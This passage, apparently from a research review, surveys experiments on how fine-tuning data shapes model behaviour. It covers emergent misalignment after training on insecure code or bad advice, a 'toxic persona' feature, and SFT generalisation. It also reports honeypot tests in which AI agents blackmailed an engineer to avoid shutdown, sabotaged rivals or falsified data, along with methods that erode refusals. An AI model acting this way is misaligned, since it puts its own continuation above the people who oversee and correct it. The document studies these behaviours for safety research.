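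In a control experiment, the insecure code stayed the same, but users now asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. A model trained on these examples showed almost no misalignment. Since the code had the same faults as before, the faults alone can't explain the effect. In the original examples the assistant deceives a user who trusts it, whereas in the control it does what the user asked.

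*Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar contrast without any fine-tuning. In its experiments, a model's prompt contained eight pieces of bad financial advice, either as an assistant's past answers or as documents with the same text. The model then gave misaligned answers to 32.4% of unrelated questions when the advice appeared as past answers and 0.7% when it appeared as documents. With bad sports advice, the rates were 33.8% and 1.0%. Learning from a prompt may work differently from fine-tuning, but here too the result depended on who appeared to be speaking.

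The effect also occurs outside code. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. Training on wrong answers caused misalignment in every field, while training on correct ones did not. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting when asked for quick ways to make money. Safety training made little difference, since a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests became misaligned to a similar degree.

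### Evidence for a character already in the model

Pretraining data includes the words of honest experts, con artists, satirists and villains, and a pretrained model can continue text in the voice of any of them. Perhaps fine-tuning on bad advice makes one of these voices more likely, rather than creating a harmful character from scratch.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into a large number of features, many of which people can interpret. They trained it on GPT-4o's activity as the model processed pretraining text. They then compared GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad examples, picked the 1,000 features whose activity had increased most, and tested what each one did.

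The most influential feature, named the "toxic persona", responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Adding it to the original GPT-4o's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations reduced their misalignment. Several of the next most influential features related to sarcasm and satire. In the mixing experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the examples were bad, before any misaligned answers appeared in the tests.

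Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a reasoning model, o3-mini, for wrong answers without showing it examples of them, and it too became misaligned. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned taking on a "bad boy" persona. The reward was a single number, so it couldn't have contained a description of that persona.

These experiments show that the feature affects behaviour and comes from pretraining, at least in GPT-4o. They don't show that one character explains all of the fine-tuned models' behaviour. The insecure-code model tended to talk about control and invading privacy, while the bad-advice models gave harmful recommendations, and no single feature reproduced the behaviour of any of these models.

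### Objections and newer replications

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* that bad behaviour spreads to new prompts according to how similar they are to the training data, not because the model adopts a general evil persona. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each of 822 prompts was from the training examples in the model's internal representations. The closer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. When they instead told models to act evil, they found no consistent pattern like this.

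They also changed the format of the training data while keeping its content. For example, they turned bad medical advice about donating blood into a Python function that returned the same advice. Changing the format cut the misalignment rate by about half on average, and advice produced more misalignment than code. This may partly explain why insecure code causes less misalignment than bad advice, since most of the test questions look more like requests for advice.

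The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time, which removes much of the noise, and reported the network layer that gave the best result. Distance predicts where the harm will appear, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on insecure code should become malicious rather than careless. A persona that the model adopts more strongly in familiar settings would produce the same pattern. Their results do count against the simplest version of the persona account, in which the model becomes equally evil everywhere.

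Other critics doubt that the effect is common or stable. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports the persona account but cites a replication by Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) that found consistent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, and Dickson (2025), who found rates well under 1%. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) produced misalignment but found it very sensitive to minor properties of the training data, such as response length.

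Other recent replications found large effects. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), the open model OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers more than 40% of the time after training on wrong advice about cars, careers or education, up from less than 5%. As Li and colleagues would predict, the rate was highest on questions about safety and harm, which are closest to the training data.

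The broadest comparison so far helps to explain why the results disagree. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, trained eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They left out test questions on the subject of the training data. They report each change as a share of the room left for the model to get worse:

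change = (rate after − rate before) ÷ (1 − rate before)

For example, a rise from 50% to 75% gives a change of 0.5. The average change across all datasets and behaviours was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Models trained on correct answers to the same prompts hardly changed. Size didn't explain the differences between models. Qwen3.8-27B may have changed so little because the training method altered only some parts of its unusual architecture. Part of Ministral's change may be a loss of ability, since it also got worse at ordinary tasks.

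After training on insecure code, the original cause of the effect, these models scored an average of 0.00 on Betley's eight questions, although discrimination rose by 0.18. A replication that uses insecure code and only those eight questions could therefore easily show no effect, while one that trains a susceptible model on bad advice shows a large one. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

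### Why harmful advice might spread when slips in mathematics do not

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, wrong answers in mathematics caused about as much misalignment as wrong advice in the other fields, even though mathematics has no moral content. So the experiments on reasoning traces, in which students got better at mathematics after learning from thousands of wrong solutions, don't show that errors in mathematics are safe. One of Domingues and colleagues' datasets of bad mathematics produced a score of 0.00 on Betley's questions but raised deception by 0.31.

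A better explanation may be how the errors came about. The wrong solutions in the reasoning experiments came from a teacher that was trying to solve the problem, whereas Wang and colleagues asked a model for wrong answers. The two kinds of error imply different things about the speaker. Someone who starts counting from 2 instead of 1 in an otherwise sound solution is probably honest and made a mistake, but someone who tells a worried patient never to see a doctor is probably malicious, joking or indifferent to the patient.

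The odds equation from the discussion of underspecification makes this more precise. Suppose a careful adviser would give a certain piece of dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers and a malicious one would give it every second time. A single such demonstration multiplies the odds of "malicious" to "careful" by 500. If both would make the counting slip equally often, that slip leaves the odds unchanged, and the sound steps around it favour the careful speaker. (The numbers are invented, and training doesn't calculate odds in this way, but it does favour whatever makes the demonstrations more probable.)

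A third possibility is a speaker who gives bad advice about money but behaves well otherwise. Bad financial examples fit this speaker as well as they fit a generally malicious one, so which one the model learns depends on its pretraining prior. Few people in ordinary text are bad only in their financial advice, so the prior favours the malicious one. Epifano cites a test of this step by Soligo and colleagues (2026), who found that a model learned the narrow behaviour only when they added a penalty for drifting from the original model. Otherwise it learned the broad behaviour, which was also more stable.

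The security-class control supports another part of the explanation, that the apparent purpose of an answer matters and not just its content. The steering experiments support the claim that a character from pretraining can cause the harmful answers, though only in one model. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, subtle errors caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. This fits the explanation, because a subtle error with convincing technical detail suggests a speaker who knows better, while an absurd one may be a joke. But their grader counted absurd answers as incoherent rather than misaligned, and models trained on obvious errors gave more absurd answers, so the grading may account for the difference.

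No experiment has yet compared honest mistakes with deliberate errors directly. The reasoning experiments measured the students' accuracy but not their behaviour towards people, so they can't rule out some misalignment. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same mathematics problems, one on a teacher's honest mistakes and the other on deliberate errors, with equal numbers of wrong answers and solutions of similar length. Both copies would then answer the same questions about power, money and harm. If they behaved alike, the speaker's apparent intentions would not explain the difference between the earlier results, and the large amount of sound reasoning in the honest traces would become the more likely reason.

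## Experiments that vary what the examples cover

To measure how much coverage matters, researchers keep the answers correct, or nearly so, and change which prompts, rules and situations the examples include.

### A thousand selected examples

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 examples, at a time when instruction datasets often held millions. They took 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short fiction, wrote 200 themselves, and drew the last 50 from a public collection of language tasks. They wanted the prompts to vary widely and the responses to share one helpful style.

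Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other chatbots. They rated LIMA's answer equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4 and in 65% of comparisons with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained on human feedback. They also tended to prefer LIMA to the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 examples.

Zhou and colleagues took this as support for their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment teaches it which format to use when responding to users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough for alignment.

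Zhou and colleagues also varied the training data for a smaller model, with ChatGPT grading the answers for helpfulness from 1 to 6. Filtering 2,000 Stack Exchange examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Filtered Stack Exchange examples, which cover many kinds of question, led to higher grades than the same number of wikiHow articles, which are well written but all answer "how to" questions. The two sites differ in other ways too, as the researchers acknowledge. Increasing the number of Stack Exchange examples up to 16-fold made no clear difference.

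Coverage had its clearest effect on conversations. None of the 1,000 examples had more than one turn, and the model failed in 15 of 42 turns when people chatted with it. The team then added 30 conversations and retrained the model, which failed in 1 of 46 turns. Only 13 examples showed a full or partial refusal, and the model responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts. It did worse when the bad intent was implicit. For example, when a user planned to secretly drug a neighbour's barking dog, the model recommended a drug and explained how to give it.

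The main weakness of this evidence is that the graders may have rewarded style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares a model trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, such as school mathematics. The task-specific models did far better on their tasks. But when GPT-4o judged the mathematics answers using LIMA's comparison prompt, it preferred those from the LIMA-trained model, even though many of them were wrong.

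Newer results are harder to describe as a change of style. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 long, correct solutions to mathematics problems, and its score on the AIME 2024 competition rose from 14.7% to 66.0%. Training on only the final write-ups, with the thinking removed, raised the score to 17.0%. Training on long reasoning about the number puzzle Countdown, which contains no competition mathematics, raised it to 41.7%. The mathematical knowledge must have come from pretraining, as the hypothesis says, but the model also learned a way of working that made this knowledge much more useful. A weaker model, InternLM2.5-20B, gained almost nothing from the Countdown data (1.7% to 2.3%), so the result depends on what the model learned in pretraining.

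### Does SFT only memorise?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether a model can follow a rule that differs from the one in its training examples. In their card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards to make 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In their navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "north" and had to use "left" and "right" in the test. The prompt always stated the current rule.

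The table gives scores under the new rules for a Llama model with 11 billion parameters. The navigation scores are shares of correct steps.

| Task | Starting point | After reinforcement learning | After SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, described in text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Cards, shown as images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Navigation, described in text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Navigation, shown as images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |

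Reinforcement learning improves performance only slightly in the card game, while SFT reduces it substantially in every task. Chu and colleagues still found SFT useful as a first stage, because it stabilised the model's output format enough for reinforcement learning to work.

A fall from 80.8% to 1.3% could mean that the model could no longer navigate, or that it kept answering "north" regardless of the instructions in the prompt. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) used Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, to distinguish between these two possibilities. They trained a Qwen model on 3,981 expert moves, always with the commands "up", "down", "left" and "right". It solved 98% of test puzzles with those commands and none when the prompt replaced them with numbers, letters or other symbols.

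They then made a fake version of the test, in which the prompt specified numbers but the program accepted only the old words. The model solved 93% of these puzzles, so it could still play Sokoban but had learned to ignore the part of the prompt that never changed in training.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands in each training example with random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. Similarly, they used several mappings for card values instead of one. They also tried demonstrations with worked reasoning. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates. The harder puzzles have a larger grid and two boxes.

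| Training | Sokoban, same commands | Sokoban, new symbols | Sokoban, harder puzzles | Cards, same values | Cards, J, Q and K all 7 | Cards, J, Q and K 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 25% | 6% |
| Answers only, varied prompts | 91% | 84% | 9% | 78% | 70% | 7% |
| Worked reasoning | 100% | 22% | 28% | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| Worked reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 100% | 40% | 96% | 93% | 89% |
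| Reinforcement learning | 90% | 55% | 10% | 93% | 87% | 80% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands. But in the last column, which uses the same card values as Chu and colleagues' test, varied prompts made almost no difference without worked reasoning. None of the training mappings gave a card a value above 10, so a model trained on bare answers had never practised with 11, 12 or 13. Fixed prompts therefore can't fully explain the original failure in the card game. The fake test also supports this conclusion for this model, which solved only 1% of the fake problems in the card game, whereas a Llama model solved 68%.

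SFT on worked reasoning also relied on reinforcement learning. The reasoning came from a Qwen3-8B model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on the same tasks by reinforcement learning, and they kept only its correct responses. They list no reinforcement-learning run with varied prompts, so it is fairer to compare reinforcement learning with SFT on worked reasoning and fixed prompts. In that comparison, neither method did better in every case. With five cards instead of four, reinforcement learning gave the Llama model its best score, 37% against 23% for worked reasoning with varied prompts. Lin and colleagues tested only two tasks and two models.

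Stopping too early can also make SFT look worse than it is. After one pass through the mathematics data, the Qwen3-14B model that Ren and colleagues trained was much better at mathematics, but it had gained little on some other tasks and had become worse at following instructions. With more passes, most of these scores recovered and ended above where they had started. After eight passes, its score on a programming test had risen from 37.5% to 55.1%, though it had trained on no programming problems. The model's answers were longest when its scores were lowest and became shorter as the scores recovered.

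The improvement also depended on data quality. Training on NuminaMath, a public dataset whose solutions Ren and colleagues consider low-quality, cut the programming score to 20.4%. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also attributes the gap partly to data, and proposes filtering the training examples for models that work with images.

Together, these results are evidence against the claim that SFT can only memorise. They support the narrower claim that a model trained on bare answers under one fixed instruction will probably ignore a new instruction.

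### Varied instructions and varied problems

A wider range of problems does not always help, even though varied prompts help so much. Yu and colleagues, whose student models learned almost as much from wrong mathematical solutions as from right ones, sampled 64,000 solutions for each training set. The sets ranged from 128 solutions to each of 500 problems to 4 solutions to each of 16,000. They kept the correct solutions and trained four different student models on each set. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was virtually the same throughout the range.

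Ren and colleagues found that training repeatedly on a small set could work better than training once on a larger one. Eight passes through about 2,500 examples gave 61.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 48.0% for one pass through about 20,000, with the same amount of training. Eight passes through the larger set gave 66.0%, but took eight times as much computation. So a wider range of problems helped once the model had seen each one often enough.

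These results don't contradict the Sokoban experiment, because the two kinds of variety do different work. The Sokoban demonstrations included thousands of positions but only one set of commands. They fit two rules equally well:

- answer with the word that the prompt assigns to the right direction
- answer with "up", "down", "left" or "right"

As in the refund example, more examples of the same kind would not help. Lin and colleagues took their card games from a collection of 800,000 demonstrations, but a model trained on all of them still would not learn whether to read the stated card values or assume that a king is worth 10.

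Yu and colleagues' experiment had no such ambiguity, because every training and test prompt asked for the solution to a mathematics problem. If the students mainly learned how to complete a long derivation, they could practise that on 500 problems, particularly with many different solutions to each.

LIMA's comparison of websites may show the same distinction. The wikiHow articles covered 2,000 different subjects, but the user always wanted the same kind of thing.

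The finding about 500 problems has limits. Yu and colleagues chose the problems at random from a varied collection, so the set probably still covered the main branches of competition mathematics. A set of 500 triangle problems might have done worse. A small number of prompts also can't be enough when the model has to learn facts from the examples, because extra answers to the same question add no new facts.

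### Combinations that never appear

Real requests often combine familiar parts in new ways, and there are quickly too many combinations to demonstrate them all. Wang, Wu and colleagues at Berkeley studied this problem with a simulated robot arm in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks* (2026). The robot puts one of four objects into one of four containers and then presses one of four buttons, which makes 64 possible tasks.

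Wang and colleagues first trained a robot on four tasks that together included every object, container and button once. The robot did these four well but succeeded in only 0.4% of attempts at the other 60. They then fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, and its success rate on the 60 rose to 54.7%. A robot trained from scratch with the same total amount of data did much worse. The researchers conclude that the first robot already had the necessary skills but couldn't connect them to new instructions.

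The paper describes these 60 tasks as outside the training distribution, but that is true only of the first round of training. By the time the robot reached 54.7%, it had seen each task once. The result shows that the robot needed little extra data, but it doesn't show that the robot could handle combinations nobody had demonstrated.

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used 16 tasks instead of four, chosen so that every pair of choices appears exactly once: each object with each container, each object with each button, and each container with each button. To construct such a set, one can number the options of each kind from 0 to 3, take all 16 pairs of object and container, and pick the button whose number is the remainder when the sum of the other two is divided by 4. Sixteen is the smallest possible number of tasks because there are 48 pairs to cover and each task covers three.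 A robot trained on these tasks succeeded in 78.2% of attempts at the 48 tasks it had never seen. With the same number of demonstrations spread over all 64 tasks, the success rate was 78.6%.

The saving grows with the number of choices. Five choices with four options each give 1,024 combinations, but 16 well-chosen ones can include every pair of options from different choices. Wang and colleagues warn that longer tasks may depend on combinations of three or more choices, which a set like this does not fully cover.

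The loss on the training tasks did not show how well a robot would do on other tasks. It was 0.0065 for a robot trained on 4 tasks and 0.0067 for one trained on 16. On tasks outside the training set, the first robot had a loss of 0.034 and succeeded less than 1% of the time, while the second had a loss of 0.0076 and succeeded 82% of the time.

Covering different pairs matters more when one part of a request affects another. In a harder task, the robot had to put two objects into different containers, but the instruction named only the second object's container, so the right place for the first object depended on the instruction about the second. Wang and colleagues kept the number of training tasks the same but included fewer pairings of first object and second container. With fewer pairings, the robot more often put both objects into the same container. A developer who knows which parts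 of a request affect one another can devote most of the demonstrations to combinations of those parts.

But adding broad data didn't always help. When Wang and colleagues took the robot trained on the 16 well-chosen tasks and fine-tuned it on one demonstration of each of the 64 tasks, it got worse at both those 16 tasks and the others. They suggest that it overfitted to the 64 new demonstrations. Although a small corrective set can repair a model with a large gap in what its examples cover, it can damage a model without one.

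The robot's controller was also a small network trained from scratch, apart from its image encoder. A pretrained language model has been trained on many more combinations before fine-tuning, so it may need less coverage from the demonstrations. The evidence from human demonstrations is weak because a robot trained on them succeeded only about 12% of the time, both on combinations it was trained on and on new ones.

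### Demonstrations of recovery

An expert's trajectories rarely include the states that a weaker agent gets into. DAgger was designed to close this gap, and Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Corrected Actions*, tried several ways to do this for language-model agents. A student model attempted each training task 16 times, and a stronger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviewed every step. When the stronger model judged a step wrong, it explained the mistake and gave a better action.

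Zeng and colleagues then trained students in three ways. One group learned only the corrected action, with the mistake removed. A second group saw their own mistake, followed by a message that it was wrong, and learned to write an explanation and then the corrected action. The training loss excluded the mistake, so these students could learn from it without learning to copy it. A third group imitated the expert's own trajectories.

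The table shows success rates on τ², the customer-service benchmark, and on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent must find and buy an item that fits a description.

| Benchmark and student | Untrained | Expert's trajectories | Corrected actions | Explanations and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ², Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 50.4% | 35.9% | 46.6% |
| τ², Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 53.8% | 49.7% | 52.1% |
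| τ², Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 53.3% | 52.1% | 60.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 19.1% | 54.6% | 65.3% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 16.4% | 59.2% | 62.6% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 15.0% | 31.6% | 58.9% |

On WebShop, imitating the expert was worse than no training. The students kept searching for new items until they ran out of turns. On τ², plain imitation beat training on explanations and corrections for two of the three students, and an equal mixture of the two methods did better than either for those students (53.7% and 60.1%). For the third student, the mixture was worse than explanations and corrections alone. So demonstrations in the student's own states are a useful addition to expert trajectories, but they can't always replace them.

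These columns differ in more than the states they cover. The expert also saw reference solutions and scoring criteria when it reviewed the students' work, which may be why the smallest student scored 65.3% on WebShop and the expert only 53.1%. When the expert lacked that information, the students' scores on τ² fell by 7.5 percentage points on average, and the two Gemma students ended well below those that had imitated the expert. The students' data also included their own correct steps, at a low weight, which may have prevented the endless searching.

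Students that learned only to explain their mistakes, without seeing the right action for those steps, did better in all eight comparisons than students that saw the same mistakes but learned only the right action. This may be because an explanation names the rule that was broken, which applies to other cases, while a corrected action fits one situation.

Developers already use demonstrations of recovery from mistakes to train products. *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (SeerRay Team, 2026) describes an agent that operates phone apps by tapping and typing. On real phones it encounters expired logins, permission requests and payment checks, which are largely missing from recordings of successful runs. Annotators replay its failed runs, find the step where it went wrong, and write down the correct action and the reason for it. A teacher model also monitors the agent and takes over if it keeps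 repeating itself or strays from the task. The teacher then finishes the task, which produces a demonstration that starts from the situation the agent's mistakes created. The finished agent completed 72.0% of tasks on the team's own test with real phones and 78.9% on AndroidWorld, a public benchmark. It had also gone through two stages of reinforcement learning, so we can't tell from these scores how much the recovery demonstrations contributed.

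Real robot failures are expensive to collect. *XPACE* (XPENG Robotics, 2026) therefore uses a video-prediction model to generate small deviations from an expert's movements, each followed by a return to the right path. It reports that fine-tuning on these synthetic recoveries improved how well a real humanoid robot completed its tasks. It uses recordings of real failures only to train the video-prediction model, so the robot never learns to imitate them.

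### What harmless examples do to refusals

Most instruction sets contain nothing harmful and few refusals. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models already trained to refuse dangerous requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat. They trained for one pass on Alpaca and Dolly, two ordinary instruction sets, as a customer with no bad intentions might. The models became more likely to answer harmful requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety declined more for some kinds of harm than for others, so a test that covered only a few kinds could have missed the decline. Poorly chosen training settings made the problem worse.

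A set where every prompt gets a helpful answer has a gap in coverage, because its examples fit the rule "help with everything" as well as "help unless the request is dangerous". Earlier training gives the model a strong tendency to follow the second rule, but nothing in the new examples maintains it.

The effect also depends on which harmless examples the developer uses. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports that He et al. (2024) selected ordinary examples that resembled harmful ones, either in the model's internal representations or in how they would change its parameters, and found that training on them weakened safety. *Safety Offset Learning* instead constructs its examples. It rewrites the instructions for harmless tasks so that a safe model tends to refuse them, then pairs the new instructions with the original harmless answers, so a reviewer who read only the answers would find nothing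 wrong. Each example trains the model to comply where it would have refused, and under some conditions this carries over to requests that are actually harmful.

Even pure mathematics can have this effect. Ren and colleagues report that training on long mathematical solutions made models more likely to answer harmful requests. The models would reason that a request might be "for educational purposes" and then comply. Training on the same problems with only the final solutions reduced safety much less, so they attribute the effect to the habits of reasoning rather than the subject. Perhaps training a model to keep trying until it solves a problem also makes it more likely to reason its way past a refusal. The models had no chat training beforehand, so the experiment shows a weakening of whatever caution pretraining had produced, not the loss of a developer's safety training.

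Other behaviour that the examples don't cover can change in either direction. On a test of following precise instructions, training on Ren and colleagues' long mathematical solutions raised Qwen3-14B's score from 64.2% to 68.9% but lowered InternLM2.5-20B's from 51.1% to 46.9%. Training on the Countdown puzzle instead lowered both models' scores, to 61.3% and 39.6% respectively.

Losing refusals differs from emergent misalignment because the model gives harmful help to people who ask for it. Training on correct answers caused almost no misalignment in the earlier experiments, but it may still have made the models easier to misuse, and tests for misalignment alone would not detect this.

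## When correct examples do not convey the principle

A model can learn from thousands of examples of good conduct and still behave badly in a situation unlike any of them. In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tested AI agents from many companies in fictional workplaces. Some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down, including Claude Opus 4, which did so in up to 96% of runs. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic looked for the cause and which training data reduced the problem.

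### A gap in Claude 4's safety training

The tests are honeypots, scenarios that give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave. In the blackmail scenario, an agent with access to company email has a goal such as serving American interests. It learns from the emails that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In the other two scenarios, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Agents that chose blackmail often recognised what they were doing. One wrote that using the affair as leverage could count as blackmail, but the stakes were high.

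Kutasov and colleagues considered three explanations. The safety training might have rewarded such behaviour by accident, the behaviour might have spread from training for other abilities, or the safety training might have left a gap that the pretraining prior filled. They favour the third. Nearly all of Claude 4's harmlessness training consisted of conversations with users, without tools, so it contained little about how an agent should act on its own.

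Several results fit this diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when a scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, as if part of its safety training applied only to a character named Claude. The model also improved faster on the honeypots when the team added tool definitions and more varied system prompts (a developer's standing instructions to a model) to some of the safety conversations used in reinforcement learning. The users' requests stayed the same, and the tools did not help answer them.

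Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work, adds that a scaled-down run of the safety training lowered the misalignment rate slightly and then stopped lowering it. This is evidence against the idea that safety training caused the problem. It is weaker evidence against the second explanation, because the run concentrated on safety data and left out most of the training for other abilities.

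### Training on examples that resemble the test

The team first had Claude write tens of thousands of scenarios similar to the honeypots, in which an agent has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They sampled the model's responses, used a model judge to remove those in which the agent chose the unethical option, and fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 of the remaining transcripts. Every demonstration showed the right action in a situation much like the test, but the rate of misaligned acts fell only from 22% to 15%.

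They then sampled responses with an added system prompt paragraph that instructed the agent to think carefully about its role, oppose deception, work openly within established rules, and argue against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. They removed the paragraph before training. Training on the best set of transcripts produced this way lowered the rate to about 3%.

Two sample transcripts show the difference. In an ordinary one, an agent that assesses damage to ships has a chance to sabotage a rival system. The agent spends most of its response on the rival's dangerous shortcuts and rejects sabotage in a couple of sentences. In one written with the extra paragraph, an agent could falsify performance data to save itself. The agent calls the performance measure inadequate, explains why changing the data would still be falsification, and decides to raise its objection through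 proper channels. A filter on actions would keep both transcripts, just as a filter on success kept both members of most *AutoMaster* pairs.

The table shows the average rate of misaligned acts across the three honeypots.

| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Size in tokens | Misaligned acts |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Ordinary refusals in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
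| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3% |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users in dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

*Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports a related failure in Llama 3.3 70B. Fine-tuning on synthetic tool-use trajectories made the model leak information more often in one of these scenarios, and filtering the trajectories hardly lowered the rate.

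### Advice to people in dilemmas

The smallest dataset in the table least resembles the test. In it, Claude advises a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the honeypots Claude itself has to act. In one example, a security architect for a power grid complains that staff must approve any automatic defence that could affect more than 10% of the network, and that attackers are exploiting the delay. He asks what the threshold should be. Claude declines to pick a number, because the decision belongs with people who know the grid and are accountable for it. Claude also asks why an automatic response once cut off 47,000 customers, and suggests letting easily reversible defences run immediately while people approve the more disruptive ones.

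Claude wrote these examples in stages. It invented scenarios based on sections of Anthropic's constitution, a document about how Claude should think and behave, then drafted and rewrote the users' prompts. It was given an extra instruction to follow the constitution when answering each prompt. Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer to fit it better.

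Kutasov and colleagues left out steps to see which ones mattered. When they skipped rewriting the prompts, the trained model's misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error of the full method. When they skipped the final rewriting of answers, the rate was 19%, barely better than the 22% before training. The unrewritten answers already came from a model instructed to follow the constitution, so careful prompts and a good instruction were not enough.

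The advice set contains no honeypots, so a low score after training on it is better evidence of a general change. The team checked this with a held-out set of automated tests for many other kinds of misbehaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, ahead of the models trained on either size of honeypot set. Anthropic states that training on prompts very similar to the honeypot test did not improve performance on the held-out tests. Such training can therefore be worse than none as a safety measure, because it lowers the score that would have revealed the problem and leaves most of the problem in place.

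Anthropic's released models offer a similar comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 trained on synthetic honeypots and had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not train on synthetic honeypots. The two models also differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiments on Sonnet 4 are better evidence.

However, the advice set was not entirely independent of the test. The pipeline that produced it began with a summary of the behaviour Anthropic was worried about, which was a model taking extreme action to advance its own interests. Claude then chose principles from the constitution that seemed relevant to that behaviour. The examples deal with much the same subject as the test, but in a different form. Results on problems that nobody had in mind when designing the data would help show how far the effect extends.

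### Documents before demonstrations

Another way to teach principles is to have the model read about them before it sees any demonstrations. Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on text that resembles its pretraining data, such as invented blog posts, academic papers and stories. Kutasov and colleagues used it to teach the constitution, together with fiction about AIs that behave well. A large set of such documents lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although none of the stories targeted blackmail. (The starting rate differs from the 22% above because this is a different test on a different starting model.)

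They also converted the documents into conversations in which a user asks about Claude's values and the assistant recites them. Models trained on these conversations remembered the constitution less accurately and made up more. The team suggests that a model trained to state unfamiliar facts in conversation may learn that the assistant invents things. This is also one explanation for why training a model on true answers it does not know does harm.

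Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, isolate the effect of documents more cleanly. A model spec, like a constitution, is a developer's description of how a model should behave. Li and colleagues trained two copies of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different documents during midtraining, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. One set of documents explained that the assistant prefers certain cheeses because they are affordable, and the other that it prefers the same cheeses because it values American culture. The researchers then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations, in which the assistant expressed those preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie.

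When the researchers asked about other subjects, the first copy preferred cheaper and more accessible art, fashion and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics. Like the refund examples, the cheese conversations fit more than one value, and the documents changed the pretraining prior that determined which one the model learned. According to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*, the documents had to present the behaviour as a consequence of the value, because including both in the same data was not enough.

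For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation. It explains how fear of being shut down can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They trained two Qwen models, each with 32 billion parameters, on 41 million tokens of documents about this spec and then on single-turn conversations that followed it. In the test, each model acted as a company's email agent and came across information that it might be replaced.

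The team compared this with a method based on the fine-tuning stage of OpenAI's deliberative alignment. In that method the model reads no documents, but its demonstrations include written reasoning about the spec.

| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 68% | 54% |
| Demonstrations with reasoning about the spec | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then demonstrations | 5% | 7% |

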